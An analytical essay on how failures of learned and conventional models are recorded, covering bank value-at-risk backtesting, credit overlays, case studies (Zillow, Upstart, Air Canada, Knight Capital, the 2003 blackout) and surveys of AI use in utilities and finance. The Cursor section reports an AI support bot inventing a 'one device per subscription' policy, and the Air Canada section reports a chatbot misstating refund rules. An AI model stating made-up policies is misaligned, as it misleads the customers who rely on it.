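Banks have a more formal system for counting a model's failures. Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a set share of days. If a trading desk has a one-day value-at-risk of $20 million at 99%, it should lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The figure doesn't indicate how much more the desk might lose on those days.

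Many banks calculate it by historical simulation:

1. The bank takes the market movements of each of the past 500 trading days.
2. It works out how much today's holdings would gain or lose under each day's movements.
3. It sorts the results from the largest loss to the largest gain.
4. One percent of 500 is five, so the fifth-largest loss is the value-at-risk.

This is a written procedure, like ERCOT's percentile formula for reserves. Other banks use statistical models of volatility or large simulations. The value-at-risk record is therefore evidence about models that depend on past data, not about neural networks in particular.

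Backtesting compares each day's result with the value-at-risk calculated beforehand. A loss larger than that figure is an exception. Under the Basel rules in force in 2020, supervisors counted exceptions over 250 trading days, and a bank with too many had to multiply its value-at-risk by a larger number to calculate its required capital. The last column applies if the model is exactly right and the days are independent.

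| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance of reaching this band or a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3 | 100% |
| 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% |
| 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% |

A good model thus has about a one-in-nine chance of a penalty in any 250-day period. The test also misses many bad models. If losses exceed a model's value-at-risk on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of staying in the lowest band. The test is imprecise because losses should exceed value-at-risk only two or three times in a year of daily data.

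### The exceptions of March 2020

Turbulent days in markets come in groups, so losses on different days are not independent. In March 2020, as lockdowns spread, US shares fell by about 12% in one day and the main index of expected volatility closed at its highest level on record. Many large banks recorded several exceptions within weeks, whereas a correct model would produce two or three in a year.

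This happens because historical simulation sets value-at-risk at the fifth-largest loss in a 500-day record. Suppose a desk's record contains only calm days, and it then suffers a series of losses three times as large as any of them. Each of the first five is an exception, because the fifth-largest loss is still from a calm day until the record contains five large losses. The value-at-risk then rises to their level, but the five exceptions have already put the desk in the penalty band, even though the bank applied its formula correctly every day.

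With a shorter record of 250 days and the third-largest loss, the figure would catch up sooner, after three exceptions, but the crisis would drop out of the record after one year instead of two. Giving recent days more weight involves the same trade-off. Gibbs and Candès's adaptive intervals also react slowly to a run of misses.

Once value-at-risk catches up, it raises capital requirements just when banks are losing money. If value-at-risk doubles and the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.4, this part of the requirement grows to nearly 2.3 times its old level. To soften the effect, the European Central Bank temporarily lowered another multiplier that it sets itself. The Bank of England's regulatory arm let banks offset the higher multiplier by holding less capital against risks outside their value-at-risk models. In June 2020 the European Union also allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions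 from 2020 and 2021 that were not caused by flaws in a bank's model.

Supporters of relief argued that the exceptions reflected an extraordinary shock and that penalties would have pushed banks to stop trading when it was most needed. That is a good reason not to raise capital requirements in a crisis, but a poor reason to ignore the exceptions as evidence. A model can follow its specification perfectly and still be unreliable when conditions change. If its owner removes the days when conditions changed, the record shows only how the model performs in conditions like those in its data. A supervisor can waive the penalty and still keep every exception in the record.

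### Overlays on credit-loss models

Banks also set money aside for loans that may not be repaid. In its simplest form the calculation is

expected credit loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost on default × amount owed

For $1 billion of loans with a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on each default, the expected loss is $12 million. The probability usually comes from a model fitted to past defaults and economic data such as unemployment. Managers add a manual adjustment to the result, called an overlay, when they think the model is wrong for present conditions.

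The relation these models relied on did not hold during the pandemic. Unemployment jumped and output collapsed, which in earlier recessions had led to many more defaults. But this time governments paid wages and supported firms, and lenders let customers postpone payments. A model based only on the old relation could predict a surge in defaults that did not come. Banks used overlays to lower some of these predictions and to add losses for sectors such as hotels and airlines, where economy-wide unemployment was a poor indicator of risk.

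Models could also underestimate defaults. A borrower on a payment holiday doesn't miss any payments, so a model that relies on missed payments may treat that borrower as safe. Some banks therefore kept overlays to cover defaults that might appear once support ended. Many models had been fitted to years of low inflation and low interest rates, so when both rose in 2022, banks added overlays for borrowers exposed to energy costs, higher mortgage payments and falling commercial property values.

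Refitting the model on pandemic data can make its predictions worse. It may learn that a jump in unemployment has little effect on defaults, which was true only because of government support. If the bank leaves those months out, it loses its most recent evidence about extreme conditions. A better model would include government support as an input, but there are few past episodes to estimate its effect from.

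An overlay can correct a problem faster than a new model, which may take months to build and approve. But it depends on judgement that outsiders find hard to check, and managers can use it to smooth profits by adding to it in good years and releasing it in bad ones. Supervisors have therefore pressed banks to tie each overlay to a particular risk instead of adding one general sum. A written condition for removing each overlay would also help, as it would have for the Italian correction to French load forecasts.

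### How corrections hide a model's errors

Suppose the credit model in the example raises its estimate from $12 million to $36 million in 2020. Managers subtract $14 million because they expect government support to work, and the bank reports $22 million. Actual losses are $10 million, so the published estimate was $12 million too high and the model's estimate was $26 million too high. An outsider who sees only the published figure will think the model is much more accurate than it is. If losses had reached $36 million, the model would have been right and the managers' adjustment would have caused the entire $14 million error.

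PJM's records have the same limitation, because its published forecast can include an operator's adjustment. Keeping separate records of each model's forecast, the blend and the adjustment would show which one went wrong and whether the operators' adjustments help.

Banks already make a similar separation when they backtest in trading. One test uses actual profits and losses, which include trades made during the day. Another calculates what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost if they had been left unchanged. If traders sell quickly in a falling market, the second test can show an exception that the first does not. The second is the better test of the model, while the first shows more about how the bank fared with people in charge.

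Published records are usually too coarse to compare one type of model with another. NESO, which operates Britain's grid, reported a demand-forecasting error of 717 megawatts for February 2026. That figure, like PJM's monthly percentages, doesn't show whether the errors came on ordinary days or in one dangerous hour. Banks disclose many of their value-at-risk exceptions and overlays, but rarely enough about the models for an outsider to make the comparison.

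Better records would still contain few extreme events. Suppose a new load model made no serious errors in five severe winter storms. If the storms were independent, the exact form of the 3/n rule would exclude only failure rates above 45% per storm. With one such storm each winter, the test would take five years, and PJM or ERCOT would probably have changed the model by then.

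## Case reports of failures and withdrawals

PJM and the banks kept using the models whose errors they recorded. Other organisations have shut a model down, brought staff back or put conventional code around it, and some have had to explain themselves to investors or a court. Readers can use their filings and statements to trace a single failure from the first decision to the final cost, but not to estimate how common such failures are. The people who explain a failure also usually have a reason to prefer one cause to another.

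### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, built its audience on the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which used pricing models to set its cash offers to homeowners. Zillow made light repairs to the homes it bought and resold them. It announced the programme's closure on 2 November 2021. On that day's earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton explained that the models had to predict prices three to six months ahead (Zillow Group, 2021).

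Zillow aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home. It gained 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. The gain was also a warning, because it too was far outside the target.

Bloomberg Businessweek reconstructed what happened at Zillow from insiders' accounts. At first, local estate agents set a price, staff compared it with the model's, and a second team in Seattle vetted the offer. Zillow later cut back these checks to make offers faster. In early 2021, house prices rose faster than the models predicted, so the offers were too low and Zillow bought fewer homes than it wanted. It raised its offers in the second quarter and bought almost 10,000 homes in the third, more than twice as many as in the quarter before.

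Renovation crews could not keep up with Zillow's purchases. The median time between buying and selling a home grew from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Zillow stopped making new offers in mid-October. Analysts at KeyBanc then found that two-thirds of the Zillow listings they examined were priced below what Zillow had paid.

In its quarterly results, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its homes by $304 million, forecast a further loss of $240–265 million and said it would cut about 25% of its workforce. On the earnings call, it estimated the other costs of closing the programme at $175–230 million. Its shares fell 32% in two days, and investors sued. In October 2026 the company agreed to settle for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval (Stempel, 2026). Zillow Group (2026) expects the settlement to cost it $165 million after insurance payments. Adding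 the 2021 write-down and estimates brings the total to roughly $900 million.

Zillow kept the Zestimate and replaced the programme with services that help people sell a home without Zillow buying it, rather than with a better pricing model. Its models were again used for advice.

### Why Zillow overpaid

Barton blamed forecast error. The pandemic had frozen the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate, and the models had been wrong in both directions by more than Zillow had thought possible from its simulations. He added that it would be naive to treat such events as exceptions and carry on. Later events at Zillow's rivals give this explanation some support. Redfin closed its own home-buying business in November 2022, and Opendoor, the largest company in the market, lost about $1.4 billion that year as interest rates rose.

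Testing may also have made Zillow's models look better than they were. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) examines the Zestimate, not Zillow Offers, and finds that such pricing models become overconfident. Zillow judged the Zestimate's accuracy by comparing it with later sale prices. But if buyers and sellers rely on the published estimate, sale prices move toward it, and the measured error shrinks even when the estimate is wrong. This feedback loop would not arise with expert-written rules, because nobody refits them to the resulting sales.

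A second explanation is selection by sellers. Bloomberg Businessweek puts the Zestimate's median error at 6.9% for homes that are not on the market. Errors of that size can average out over thousands of purchases, but only if owners are as likely to sell when the offer is too low as when it is too high. Amit Seru, a Stanford finance professor interviewed in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), argues that they are not. Owners know about problems such as damp and noisy neighbours, which are usually missing from the model's data.

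Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 homes and values each at $400,000, but half are worth $380,000 and half $420,000. If the company offers $400,000 for each, only the owners of the $380,000 homes accept, so it loses $20,000 on every purchase even though the model's average error across all 100 homes is zero. A test on past sales would not have revealed this, because those sellers were not choosing whether to accept the model's price. Seru and three colleagues had described the problem in a December 2020 working paper. They advised buying only standard homes in neighbourhoods where prices are easy to judge, and Seru thinks Zillow strayed too far from that approach.

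The third explanation is that managers overrode the model. The investors' allegations appear in a 2024 court order, included in an appendix that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. They allege that Zillow began "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its rivals, and that purchasing managers in the project added overlays of up to 7% to the model's offers. They also allege that Zillow cut the work and the rates it offered contractors, and that many contractors then turned down its jobs, which would help to explain the backlog. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed its manual overlays until 9 and 17 November, at least a week after it had blamed its forecasts.

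In the example above, a 7% overlay raises each offer to $428,000. All 100 owners now accept, and the average loss is $28,000. Zillow wrote down about $30,000 per home. The similarity is weak evidence that the overlay caused the losses, because 7% was the alleged maximum and slow resales added to them. But an overlay of that size could have caused most of the losses without any further error by the model.

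No court has decided between these explanations, and after the settlement none is likely to. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* quotes Zillow's lawyers, who said the company had disclosed the risks of a business that "simply did not work out". The explanations are compatible. The forecasts were too low in spring, managers raised them, and the increase stayed in place as the market cooled. The higher offers then led to many more purchases. At a loss of $30,000 per home, buying 10,000 homes instead of 4,000 raises the total loss from $120 million to $300 million.

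Zillow could have seen a warning sign in its acceptance rate long before it had resale prices. In Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor* (2021), a Zillow employee in southern California said the company was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50–60%, and that "no one pumped the brakes". Barton told investors that Zillow had bought from only about 10% of serious sellers who asked, so the two figures must count different things. But a sudden rise in either would have suggested within days that Zillow's offers were too high. Written code could have paused purchases at that point, or once the company owned a set number of unsold homes.

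### Upstart's lending models

Upstart, a US lending company, uses learned models to estimate borrowers' risk of default and set their interest rates. Banks and investors supply most of the money for the loans. In 2021, Upstart processed roughly 70% of its loans without involvement by its staff.

Government payments during the pandemic had helped borrowers keep up with their loans. As the support ended, defaults rose, and many loans made in 2021 performed worse than Upstart had predicted. Interest rates were also rising, so investors wanted higher returns and bought fewer loans. Upstart itself held about $600 million of loans by the spring of 2022, and its shares fell 56% in one day in May after it cut its revenue forecast. Its revenue dropped from $849 million in 2021 to $514 million in 2023, and it lost about $350 million over 2022 and 2023, not counting the losses of investors in the loans.

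Upstart maintained that its models still ranked borrowers well, but a model can rank borrowers correctly while the interest rates based on its predictions are far too low. If borrowers with predicted default rates of 4% and 12% actually default at 8% and 24%, the ranking is correct, but an interest rate that covers the predicted losses covers only half of the actual losses. Many lenders that used conventional credit scores also saw more defaults in those years, so the case doesn't show that fixed rules would have done better. Rising interest rates would have reduced Upstart's lending even if its predictions had been right.

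Investors provided the safeguard that worked: they saw repayments coming in below forecast and stopped buying Upstart's loans. Upstart had no internal limit on how much it lent while the outcomes of recent loans were unknown. It kept its models and in 2023 began to publish an index of how much the economy was raising or lowering credit losses. With the index at 1.5, for example, a borrower whose risk would be 4% in normal conditions has an expected risk of 6%. This separates the ranking of borrowers from the overall level of risk, so staff can adjust the level without refitting the ranking. But Upstart estimates the index from repayments, so a sudden recession would show up in it only after borrowers had begun to miss payments.

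### Liability for a chatbot's statements

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excluded claims made after travel.

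In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), this small-claims body in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including 651 in damages. It applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, under which a customer must show that:

1. the company owed the customer a duty of care;
2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
3. it made the statement negligently;
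4. the customer reasonably relied on the statement;
5. the customer suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers have no way of knowing that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

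The third condition leaves open how much care a company must take to avoid being negligent. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but it didn't say how much testing would have been enough. A retailer that had tested its agent on 3,000 conversations and found no errors could argue that it had been careful, even if the agent misled the next customer. A court might reply that reasonable care includes honouring what the agent said once a customer points out the mistake. An Air Canada representative had admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

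The decision carries limited weight as a precedent. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. In a message to other academics, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

The Air Canada case is also weak evidence about learned models. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. A scripted chatbot with an outdated answer could have made the same mistake. With either kind, the airline could have kept the chatbot's answer consistent with the web page by drawing both from a single policy text. Staff with authority to approve a refund of a few hundred dollars would have settled the matter without a hearing. After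 the decision, journalists could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website.

### An invented policy at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, were unexpectedly logged out. When one of them wrote to the company, an AI support bot called "Sam" replied in an email, quoted by eWeek, that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule, but angry users spread the claim before co-founder Michael Truell corrected it on Reddit. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists reported subscription cancellations but gives no number, so the loss is unknown.

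A useful check would have required the bot to attach the relevant passage of company policy to any rule it stated, and sent the email to staff if no passage existed. A cap on refunds or a check on tool calls would not have helped, because the bot only wrote an email. The agent tests that compare a final database with the correct one could have missed the error for the same reason. The user would have had more reason to doubt the answer if Cursor had disclosed that Sam was not a person. Cursor kept AI as the first step in email support but began to label the replies.

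### Staff cuts, returning staff and scripted steps

Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that answered calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

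The bank's own figure seems too small to justify the cuts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work. At 30 hours on the phone per week, that is the work of 11 people. The average call would have to last about 40 minutes to occupy all 45. The bank may have expected further reductions, but then it would have been removing its fallback based on a forecast. The error was in the staffing decision, and the case doesn't show that the bot gave wrong answers. The union provided the safeguard by challenging the decision before the staff had gone.

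In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that resolution times had fallen from 11 minutes to under two, and repeat enquiries by 25%. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting remote human agents with flexible hours.

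Klarna changed its fallback but kept the assistant, although some accounts presented this as the failure of AI customer service. Later in 2025 the company said the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents. Flexible workers also suit a desk whose queue can grow suddenly, provided they get enough cases to stay in practice. Klarna has not published the error rates that would show whether the early savings reduced the accuracy of its answers.

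Salesforce added more written code to the customer-service agents it sells to other companies. One customer, the home-security company Vivint, had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce set up a fixed trigger to send the survey instead. A Salesforce executive said that language models can start to omit instructions when given more than about eight. In October 2025, Salesforce introduced Agent Script, which lets a business write the steps that must always happen and leave the rest of the conversation to the model.

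Skipping a survey costs a company almost nothing, but skipping identity checks as often could be expensive. Salesforce had a commercial reason to present the change as an improvement rather than a correction. The change is still informative, because a company that sells language-model agents decided that its customers also needed deterministic code paths.

### Knight Capital and the 2003 blackout

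Deterministic software has caused losses on the same scale. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, used a program to split customers' orders and send them to stock exchanges. In July 2012 it installed a new version to handle a new type of order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later established what went wrong:

1. The new version reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
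2. In 2005, programmers had moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function afterwards.
3. A technician copied the new version to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.
4. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when to stop.

In 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new version from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue by outside investors and merged with another firm the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

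Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no code enforced it, and by the end of the morning the account held positions worth billions.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working soon after 2:14 p.m., with no indication on the control room's screens. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down without the operators receiving an alarm. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a brief fault on one of those lines, the operators found no alarm and did not follow up on the call. The failure spread across the northeastern US and Ontario shortly after 4 p.m. and cut off power to about 50 million people. The joint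 US and Canadian inquiry estimated the US cost at $4–10 billion.

The backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later, in a common-cause failure. The technical staff restarted the servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms worked. A second safeguard, the regional grid operator's tool for estimating the state of the network, was unavailable for much of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to correct a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

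Engineers searched millions of lines of code for weeks before the manufacturer, General Electric, traced the fault to a race condition, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two operations. General Electric said that the software had run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate was then likely to be below about one in a million hours. If 100 control rooms ran the program, a rate at that limit would still mean almost one failure a year across all of them.

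### Safeguards for both groups

| Safeguard | Failures involving learned models | Failures of written code |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on total exposure that code enforces | Unsold homes at Zillow; loans with unknown outcomes at Upstart | Shares in Knight's account |
| A warning that reaches someone who can stop the system | Zillow's acceptance rate | Knight's 97 emails; a signal that FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped |
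| A second source of the same facts | Policy text for the chatbots at Air Canada and Cursor | The neighbouring utility's readings in 2003 |
| A small start | Commonwealth Bank's job cuts, made in stages as calls fell | Knight's new version, tried first on a few orders |
| A tested way back | Staff at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank | A rehearsed shutdown at Knight; a working backup at FirstEnergy |

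None of these safeguards requires anyone to understand how the model or program works internally. The case for the enforced limit is the strongest, because it would have worked whatever the cause. Zillow could have capped its losses without knowing whether forecasts, sellers or managers were to blame, and Knight could have capped its losses without finding Power Peg. But people can raise a limit, and managers who wanted to catch up with a rival might well have raised Zillow's.

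How fast losses build up determines which of the other safeguards are useful. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so only an automatic stop could have saved most of the money. Zillow had months to act, so a weekly meeting of managers with the authority to pause purchases might have been enough.

The two groups differ most in what happened afterwards. Investigators found the exact faults at Knight and FirstEnergy, and programmers could remove them. Zillow's losses still have competing explanations five years later. If a learned model contributed, no single line of code explains how, and refitting it would not have dealt with sellers who had information the model lacked. A reviewer could also have found Knight's fault in advance by asking what the old flag did. FirstEnergy's was a timing fault, which people can miss even when they read code line by line, and in practice a reviewer could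 not have found it in advance.

Some of the learned-model cases were not failures of learning. Commonwealth Bank misjudged its staffing, and Zillow's managers allegedly raised the offers. How Air Canada's chatbot worked is unknown, so its failure can't be clearly attributed to learning. Replacing only the model would have left an organisation exposed to the same mistakes.

### Failures that stay private

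These cases became public because Zillow and Upstart had to report to shareholders, Moffatt went to a tribunal, Cursor's customer posted on Reddit and a union fought the job cuts. An agent that underpays refunds by a few dollars or a lender's model that turns away good applicants may never attract attention. Companies also tend to describe a withdrawal as a change of strategy. The public cases therefore overrepresent sudden, expensive and embarrassing errors.

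Nobody knows the number of deployments either. Twenty public failures would be alarming among 200 systems but reassuring among 20,000, and either failure rate would be too low if most failures stayed private. Comparing individual cases from the two groups is no better a guide to risk, because Knight and the 2003 blackout are famous examples from decades of deterministic software, which has made far more decisions than language-model agents have.

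No published inquiry appears to have traced a major blackout to a learned model. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 followed a cascade of excessive voltage, and the faulty Texas reserve figures of 2026 came from a simulation and its data processing. This is only weak evidence that learned models are safe, because control room operators mostly use them as advice. An operator who sees a poor forecast can still schedule more plants, and an inquiry would then record a human decision. Blackouts on the scale of the one in 2003 are also so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if learned models had doubled the risk.

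## Surveys and audits of utilities and financial firms

Surveys, unlike case reports, also reach organisations where nothing has gone wrong. But respondents describe their own systems, and the organisations that answer may differ from those that don't. In an audit, an outsider checks the records instead, usually at fewer organisations.

### What grid staff know about their tools

NERC, the grid reliability body, received 47 responses to a 2024 survey on machine learning. Respondents rated their progress with each use from 0 (will not use) to 5 (in production). Load prediction had the highest average, 2.83. If all 47 answered the question, anywhere from none to 26 of them could have had a learned load model in production with that average.

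About half agreed that they would know when a tool was giving a bad answer, and 13 of the 47 respondents (28%) agreed that they would not know what to do if it failed. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%.

The half who expected to notice a bad answer may be too confident. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators worked for over an hour without realising that their alarms had stopped, and for months in 2026 ERCOT used reserve figures that were too low. A utility could test its operators by mixing altered forecasts with genuine ones in a training exercise and counting how many of the altered ones they catch.

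NERC also found that some staff did not know which of their tools used machine learning, so the other answers may be unreliable. A control room operator who thinks a forecast comes from a fixed formula also has no reason to check whether the day's weather is within a model's operating range.

A second survey, in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), asked 110 experts where machine learning could improve the tools that run power networks. The paper concludes that grid operators need to change how they organise research and development to progress faster without lowering their testing standards. The survey covered what learned models could do, so it provides little evidence of how well current ones work.

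### New York's inventory of utility AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to report on their use of AI. The order only opened an inquiry and contains no findings about whether any system works, although Walton (2026) called it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

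Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which includes Walton's story, reports that utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The Commission will then compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The first reports are due in mid-November, and utilities must file new ones twice a year after that, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The Commission plans to use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

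The regulators already knew that utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity consumption, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data for managing vegetation. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. The Commission's concerns included invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

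The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this covers both a neural network and a similar-day rule with a fixed temperature correction. If one utility listed every forecasting formula it owns and another listed only its neural networks, the first would appear to depend far more on AI. The regulator could avoid this by asking whether engineers fitted each system to data, and whether its output goes to a person or directly to equipment. NERC's survey suggests that utilities may also omit learned models because their staff don't know they have them.

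In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review. They said utilities certainly use AI but the extent of that use is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In their petition, they seek details of each system, the level of human oversight and the outside suppliers involved.

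### Reconstructing what a system did

To go beyond a list, an auditor needs records of individual decisions. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) cites one expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's estimate, so it can't supply a percentage, but it identifies what an audit trail has to contain. Wilden also reports that uneven and unauditable outputs are holding back wider use.

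The first two items mostly require storing records. For a load forecast, the utility can keep the weather data the model received, the model version, the 24 hourly figures and any change an operator made. An auditor could then separate the sources of error that PJM's published figures combine.

The reason for an output is harder to record. If a written rule refuses a refund, the log can record the rule and the date that triggered it. A log of every calculation in a neural network may still contain no reason that a person could check. A language model can write an explanation, but this is another output and may not describe how the model reached its decision. An auditor can still rerun the decision with one input changed, for example to see whether a loan applicant with a higher income would have been approved. This requires the organisation or its supplier to keep the old version of the model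 working.

### The Bank of England and FCA surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, have surveyed those firms about AI four times. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) describes the third survey, which received 118 responses from banks, insurers, lenders, investment firms and payment companies. The fourth, published on 26 October 2026, received 196. It was voluntary, but all firms were encouraged to complete it, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

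Only 105 of those firms completed the full 2026 survey, and they provided most of the detailed results, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The table also uses figures from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) and, for 2024, from Lewis Silkin (2024) and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
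|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | 17% of uses | 56% of systems |
| Greatest autonomy | 2% of uses made fully autonomous decisions | 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy |
| Supplied by outside companies | 33% of uses | 39% of systems |
| Three largest cloud providers | 73% of those reported | 79% of relationships |
| Three largest model providers | 44% of those reported | 54% of relationships |

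Neither headline figure describes the whole industry. If half of all firms used AI, and those firms were six times as likely as the others to answer a survey about it, 86% of respondents would use AI.

The rise since 2024 is also uncertain, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of firms in the group that includes payment companies and exchanges. Even if no firm's use of AI had changed, the overall rate would be 76% in a sample split equally between those two groups and about 86% in a sample that was three-quarters insurers.

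Many of the other results concern a few large firms. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of all systems in 2026 and 62% of those that firms rated highly important. The percentages for important systems therefore depend more on these ten firms than on all the others combined.

### Autonomy and understanding

The 2% figures for autonomy are a share of AI uses in 2024 but a share of firms in 2026, so they don't show whether autonomy changed. Two percent of the 105 full responses is about two firms, each of which might run one autonomous agent or hundreds.

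In 2024, firms said 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Finextra reports that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. By 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions that people approved and carried out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments.

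This suggests that firms are much more cautious about letting agents act than about adopting them. But a firm's statement that people make the decisions doesn't show how much those people check the agent's recommendations. If staff accept 499 of every 500, the agent is effectively deciding, yet the survey would group the firm with one whose staff reject a third. The share of recommendations that staff overturn would be more informative, especially if the firm also recorded how often the staff were right.

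The answers about understanding are also hard to interpret. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% claimed to understand it completely. A lender can completely understand a scorecard with nine inputs, but nobody can explain a large language model's answers weight by weight. A firm that uses such a model and claims complete understanding must mean something less, such as knowing what data the model receives and what it is allowed to do. Finextra links the partial understanding to the growing use of outside suppliers, whose share of uses had risen from 17% in 2022.

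### Dependence on suppliers

Outside companies supplied 53% of the highly important systems in 2026, compared with 39% of all systems. For the highly important systems, 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500. A contract can provide compensation after a failure, but it isn't evidence of how a model will perform on a bank's own customers. For example, a supplier may have tested a fraud model on millions of payments but included few from small farms, which might be most of one lender's business.

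Suppliers can also change a model after the bank has tested it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record officials and people from industry discussing how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. After each update, as after retraining, the bank must restart its test record, so a supplier that updates every month could leave the bank permanently behind with its tests.

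The consortium's members also worried about failures that hit many firms together. Some thought this could happen even when firms use different models, because the models may share other services. For example, a bank might back up one company's fraud model with another company's, when both run on the same cloud. If the three largest cloud providers split the 79% equally, and companies chose among clouds at random, about one in five such pairs would share one of those three providers. The proportion would be higher if one provider were larger than the other two.

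Many firms described their cloud providers as both critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them, according to Lewis Silkin. This is the closest the published results come to measuring whether fallbacks work, although testing an exit plan doesn't show whether a firm can handle a sudden failure. A bank may need a year to move to another supplier, but if its fraud model stops at noon, it needs another way to check payments that afternoon.

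### What the FCA saw inside firms

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, a week before the survey results. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its contact with industry, its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator's help. These firms are not a random sample, because those in the lab chose to take part and may be more careful than most, while supervisors may pay more attention to firms that worry them.

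Most firms surveyed said they had formal arrangements for governing AI. The FCA found that some firms had deployed tools before setting up such arrangements, so staff had no clear way to report a problem or challenge a decision when risks emerged. Some also lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. These findings are compatible, because a firm that deployed AI without a governance policy could have adopted one before the survey.

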